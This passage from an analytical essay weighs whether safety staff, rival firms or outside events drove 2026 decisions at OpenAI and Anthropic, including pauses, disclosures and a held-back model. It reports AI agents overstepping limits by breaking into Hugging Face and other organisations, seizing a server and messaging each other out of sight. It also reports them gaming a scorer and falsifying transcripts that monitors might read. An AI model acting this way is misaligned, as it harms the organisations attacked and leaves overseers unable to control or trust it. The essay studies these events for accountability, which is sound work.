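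### Deals between employee groups

Alexander's most ambitious idea would address the assurance problem. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a looped transformer because Anthropic will otherwise do it first. OpenAI's employee group asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether Anthropic's staff would strike if their company built one. If both groups promise to refuse to build it, each company can be more confident that the other won't go ahead.

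He thinks competition law would treat such a deal more gently than an agreement between the companies. Unions do have an exemption, which the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) applies when a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups", such as employers. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), a New York electricians' union had worked with local manufacturers and contractors to keep outside equipment off the market. The court ruled that the union had lost its exemption by helping businesses restrain trade.

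This is a problem for Alexander's suggestion that staff should organise even at a company they trust, to make deals that its executives legally can't. If Altman and Amodei both wanted to avoid looped transformers and quietly encouraged their employees to demand it, a court might see an agreement between the two companies, with the employees as go-betweens. Alexander acknowledges that his example may be borderline legal and that much would depend on whether there was a "nod-and-wink deal". The exemption is also less likely to cover an informal group whose demand has little to do with working conditions. An employee group that made its own decision about its members' work, without management's help, would have a better case.

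Even a lawful deal might not be enough. In the earlier example, the manager delays if she thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that rivals will wait. A promise from Anthropic's staff might make her 95 per cent sure that Anthropic will wait. But if she is only 30 per cent sure that Meta will, and the two companies' decisions are independent, the chance that both will wait is still under 30 per cent. Alexander accepts that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could build the model anyway, but hopes that a deal between two groups would give the industry or the government something to copy.

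Unlike outside evaluators, some employees would know whether their company was building the forbidden design. But telling their counterparts at a rival might reveal a trade secret, which is roughly what OpenAI suspected its researchers of doing. A deal between employee groups would therefore probably also need a trusted inspector.

### Objections to staff pressure

Companies have a reasonable case for confidentiality. A competitor that learned how OpenAI had built Astra could save months of research, and an attacker might learn how to get around its monitoring. If every researcher could decide which secrets to share for the sake of safety, a company would have to treat its safety staff as a security risk and tell them less. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups, not for the right to make that decision themselves. Such rules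 would also make it easier to discipline anyone who broke them.

Managers also have legitimate authority to make decisions that some staff dislike. A company's directors are accountable to its owners and the law, whereas a dozen researchers threatening to leave are accountable to nobody. The public might not want those researchers to have a veto over a technology that affects everyone, even if they would use it cautiously. *Pacing the Frontier* largely avoids this objection because its signers asked an elected government to act. The objection is also weaker against someone who only refuses to do particular work herself, since her company can still find somebody else to do it.

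Signatories may not represent their colleagues. Mowshowitz's source estimated on the first day that about 96 per cent of the staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not signed, but some hadn't yet heard of the statement, and many work in sales or other jobs far from research. A letter shows only the minimum number of people who hold a view. An anonymous survey that asked research staff at several companies the same questions would be much better evidence of what they believe, but it would put less pressure on managers because respondents would risk nothing by answering.

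The most serious practical objection is that staff may lose access once managers see them as opponents. Balesni could discuss his proposal with a board member and post it where the chief scientist would read it. The risk managers who gained influence at Saxon did so by building tools with other managers, who probably would not have shared early drafts with people planning a strike. JS Tan, who helped organise technology workers, describes a similar change across the industry in Ashley Smith's interview *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*. He says employers at first gave way to open letters, as Google did over Project Maven, but later tired of employees telling them how to run their businesses and began to retaliate.

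Wiblin draws the opposite lesson. He thinks that public criticism and staff objections have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort, because AI companies fear that their employees will decide they are "the bad guys" and leave. Both accounts could be right about different people. A company has more reason to make concessions to hundreds of employees it can't replace than to three it can replace, and more reason to tolerate a general statement about the industry than a dispute about its own next model.

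## What moved the decisions of 2026

In 2026 the leading developers paused training, held back a model and let outsiders examine some of their records. The dates and details of these decisions give some idea of whether managers would have decided differently without their safety staff.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

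Competition is the most likely cause of the change, because the exception concerns competitors. If OpenAI and Google had made equally strict promises, Anthropic would have had less to lose by keeping its own. It is harder to tell what Anthropic's safety staff wanted. Some may have regretted the change, while others may have preferred a modest promise that managers would keep over a strict one they would abandon under pressure.

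The new condition greatly weakens the pledge. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed before July

Press reports differ on how much OpenAI's staff knew before its models attacked Hugging Face. The models were running as agents, programs that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. During training and tests, they had begun leaving notes for each other on a server meant only to supply software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that staff had failed to notice the misbehaviour for weeks. WIRED later reported that employees had noticed it months before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*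 (2026), the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

WIRED and Axios both drew on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which gives the following dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents probing the network. Responders trace this to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
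| 5–6 July | The server has failed under heavy use. Responders discover that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it with tighter restrictions |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests and link them to the break-in |

WIRED's "months" is an exaggeration, because the first sighting came six to seven weeks before the break-in. The Inquirer's version is partly right, because agents posted their first request for help on 12 May, two weeks before that sighting.

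The chronology includes no request to a senior manager to stop the tests. On 27 June the responders knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the server to get around the network, yet the advice was to carry on. Even after the server failed, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. On this account, the people who saw the problem either underestimated it or didn't alert anyone who could stop the work, and nobody overruled the safety staff.

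The two unnamed employees who told the New York Times about their emails to executives gave a less flattering account, but both accounts could be true. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The two employees say they had asked for better monitoring. Their advice may therefore have influenced the remedy, while the attack determined when executives were willing to pay for it.

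OpenAI also plans to clarify who may pause or end a run when a model misbehaves, which suggests that this was unclear in June.

### OpenAI's pauses

The first stops came within days of the discovery. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test that had led to the attack. By 23 July it had shut down work on the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Altman said on 28 July that the attack had forced the company to pause training. *Pacing the Frontier* came out that same day, after these stops, so its publication can't have caused them. Safety staff may have helped carry them out, but almost any company that found its software attacking another company would have done something similar.

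The two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August is better evidence of staff influence. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack and the early test results on Astra. Its framework calls for halting development of a model at the critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. In late July, outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the attack might already have passed that level. OpenAI reached its own conclusion about Astra almost two weeks later, on 7 August, and did not credit them.

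The Astra results might have led to a pause even without the attack, because the framework required one. After the attack, OpenAI would have needed time to rebuild its research systems even without those results. Since each cause may have been enough by itself, nobody can separate their effects.

When OpenAI moved work to more secure systems, it gave priority to safety and alignment research, which suggests that safety staff had some say. An executive who cared only about the next launch would probably have moved the commercial runs first.

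### What METR and Redwood Research added

Outside researchers pressed OpenAI for details as soon as it disclosed the attack. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt posted a list of 13 questions and requests, including whether the models had colluded, according to a second report by Fortune (2026) on 24 July. Five days later he was inside OpenAI with two METR researchers. It isn't clear whether OpenAI invited him because of his questions.

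*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible.

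OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to steal the answers to a hacking test. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not be enough.

They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read records other than those transcripts, and whether they did affects how far staff can rely on monitoring.

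The investigation can't have caused the July stops, because they came before it. It may have influenced the safeguards that followed, since OpenAI received private drafts and says the work informed its own analysis. When the investigators complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data.

However, OpenAI limited what the investigators could study. It excluded the events during training in May, its own investigation and its planned remedies, so nobody independent has confirmed its account of who noticed what before July. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

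The visit also let both sides try closer access. Korbak and colleagues recall that OpenAI was still writing its internal policies for the investigation while the work was under way. On 12 September, Amodei promised outside evaluators closer access, and Altman matched the promise the same day. The timing is unusually good evidence that one company's decision changed another's. But Altman was responding to a public promise by another chief executive, and safety staff may have had no part in it.

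### The sequence of disclosures

Four developers disclosed within two months that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists the dates.

| Company | Disclosure | Days after OpenAI | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | 0 | Hugging Face had announced the break-in |
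| Anthropic | 30 July | 9 | A review of 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | 15 | A fault in a test by Irregular, a security start-up |
| Google | 18 September | 59 | An inquiry by the Wall Street Journal |

OpenAI had little choice but to disclose that one of its models had caused the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

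Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence that one firm's announcement led another to search its own records. Nine days after OpenAI's news, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed its hacking tests and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, because Anthropic had run such tests since February 2025 and could have reviewed them at any time. It had been strengthening its security for months, so it might have found these cases eventually, but probably not that week.

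Meta's case is less clear because it might have learned of its problem from Irregular, its outside tester, rather than from a rival's announcement. Meta blamed its model's internet access on an error in the setup of Irregular's test, and Anthropic's incidents had also happened in environments run by outside organisations. A tester that works for several developers can warn all of them when it finds a fault.

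Google's case suggests that disclosures by some companies are not enough to make others disclose promptly. In May, its model broke into three companies, one by guessing a password and the other two by using credentials from a public repository. Three rivals had published similar incidents by 5 August, but Google waited another six weeks, until a newspaper asked. It may have searched its records early and kept the result private, or it may not have searched until September.

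### Anthropic's halt to tests and training

Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after discovering the three incidents. It also briefly stopped its own tests and paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the training had resumed by the time the company disclosed this on 31 August.

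Safety staff had not predicted the problem, and Anthropic later admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Staff contributed more after the discovery. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company built a new monitoring classifier during the pause and altered it so that training would not teach the model to evade the classifier. Some high-risk training tasks had to wait for human review. Anthropic stopped because of the incidents, and its technical staff probably set the conditions for restarting.

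Press reports disagree about the outside tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was ending its pause on them, while Gizmodo found no end date in the announcement.

Anthropic had also acted before the incidents came to light. Gizmodo reports that the company had about 150 product engineers working on security, reliability and privacy from early April, around the time it decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Concern about a model's abilities can therefore lead the company to give up a launch, even without an accident.

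Since the incidents, Anthropic has added a test in which a faulty hacking task has no permitted solution. The test resembles the impossible tasks that Wijk and colleagues described at OpenAI. Anthropic could have got the idea from their report or from its own incidents, so the similarity is only weak evidence that knowledge passed between the firms.

### One Astra released, another held back

OpenAI released Astra in early September, although its own researchers and outside experts had warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor (Fortune, 7 September 2026). The company had strengthened its safeguards against hacking before the launch.

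Three weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI made the opposite decision and halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. The company said it needed to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour.

The nature of the warnings may explain the difference. A model that is hard to monitor might cause unforeseen harm, but a manager can hope that other safeguards will catch it. When a model exceeds its permissions in tests, the warning is about something it has already done wrong.

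Several events in September may also have made a delay easier to defend. Altman backed pacing, a model in training got past OpenAI's network controls, the company paused training again, and the White House Accord followed on 29 September. But these events don't explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 in particular. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't explain it either, since OpenAI released the first Astra less than two months after disclosing the attack. Without the researchers' findings, OpenAI would probably have launched GPT-6.1 unless managers had decided to stop all launches. This is the year's strongest evidence that a company's own staff influenced its decisions.

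This is still not proof, because the public has not seen the researchers' advice or learned which executive made the decision, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The decision also did not mean that safety researchers' jobs were secure, as the company dismissed three of them the week it was made.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company wanted to address safety and security concerns. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay. He wanted stronger protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning a model that behaves as its developers intend.

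If leading developers are about three months apart, a six-week delay is roughly half that gap. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause even without a significant lead, but it still delayed. Under the earlier model of delay, either the expected harm had risen or the company thought that delaying on its own would set it back less than it had feared.

The delay had some practical effect. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the model's abilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time but far from all of it.

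Mills reported the same month that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were unsafe. Staff may have influenced the decision, but Amodei had called for pacing since September and could have made it without hearing from them again. Without a dated request for a delay, outsiders can't tell whether staff persuaded him or just agreed with him.

Commercial explanations are also possible. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, although the training had been due to start in November. The company may have decided before the listing and chosen a convenient time to announce it. That would explain the timing of the announcement but not why the company delayed the training, which investors had little reason to want.

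Rivals did not obviously help. A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The proposal was not a promise to delay a model of their own.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. A study that the outside evaluator METR published earlier in November may have contributed to this measure. It found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, the process the wait is meant to slow. However, Amodei had worried about this process before the study appeared.

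Public criticism had a clearer effect on Anthropic's lobbying that autumn. The company had privately circulated a draft federal law under which only the commerce secretary could request a halt to dangerous training. A single court in Washington would rule on the request, and any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin and others objected that the draft would also override state safety laws. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the provision on state laws, though Wiblin doubts that the new version will let states stop a model. He also urged Anthropic's staff to complain, but the public criticism is enough to explain the concession.

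### How strong the evidence is

The table rates the evidence that each influence changed a decision. "Strong" means that the dates or documents would be hard to explain without that influence. "Moderate" means that the evidence favours the influence but leaves a serious alternative explanation. "Weak" means that the influence is little more than plausible. The peer category includes outside evaluators, and the outside-event category includes competition.

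| Decision | Own safety staff | Peers and evaluators | Outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February | Unclear | Weak | Moderate: the new exception concerns competitors |
| OpenAI lets a hacking test continue, June | Moderate: on-call staff advised it, though they may not have belonged to a safety team | None found | None found |
| OpenAI stops its research model, July | Weak | None found | Strong: the attack |
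| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August | Moderate: the tests of Astra | Weak | Strong: the attack |
| Anthropic halts tests and some training, by August | Moderate: staff set the conditions for restarting | Moderate: OpenAI's disclosure probably prompted the review | Strong: its own incidents |
| OpenAI promises access to evaluators, September | Weak | Strong: Altman matched Amodei the same day | Moderate: the attack |
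| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Moderate to strong: researchers' concerns about this model | None found | Moderate: another failure of its controls |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Moderate: staff alarm in the same month | Weak | Weak: Amodei says there was no incident |

None of these cases offers strong evidence that safety staff at one company changed a decision at another. The two best examples of influence between firms each began with a public announcement, one by OpenAI and one by Amodei.

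### What the public record leaves out

Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which have reasons to make themselves look good. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit over what it knew before the attack, and Anthropic now has shareholders to reassure. Unnamed employees have their own reasons for talking and usually know only part of what executives considered.

Accidents are also better documented than advice, so the table probably understates the influence of safety staff. The attack on Hugging Face produced two long reports with times given to the minute, whereas a manager who takes a colleague's advice over lunch may never write it down.

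Suppose staff at a developer raise 100 concerns in a year. Managers act on 60 and ignore 40, one of which leads to a public accident. Outsiders who learn only about the accident will think that managers never listen. If the company then publicises five of the concerns it acted on, outsiders will see a record of five out of six, or 83 per cent. They have no way to find out that the true figure is 60 per cent.

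METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder. Such logs would show more about how warnings influence decisions if they also recorded who gave each warning, when, and what the manager decided, even when nothing went wrong.
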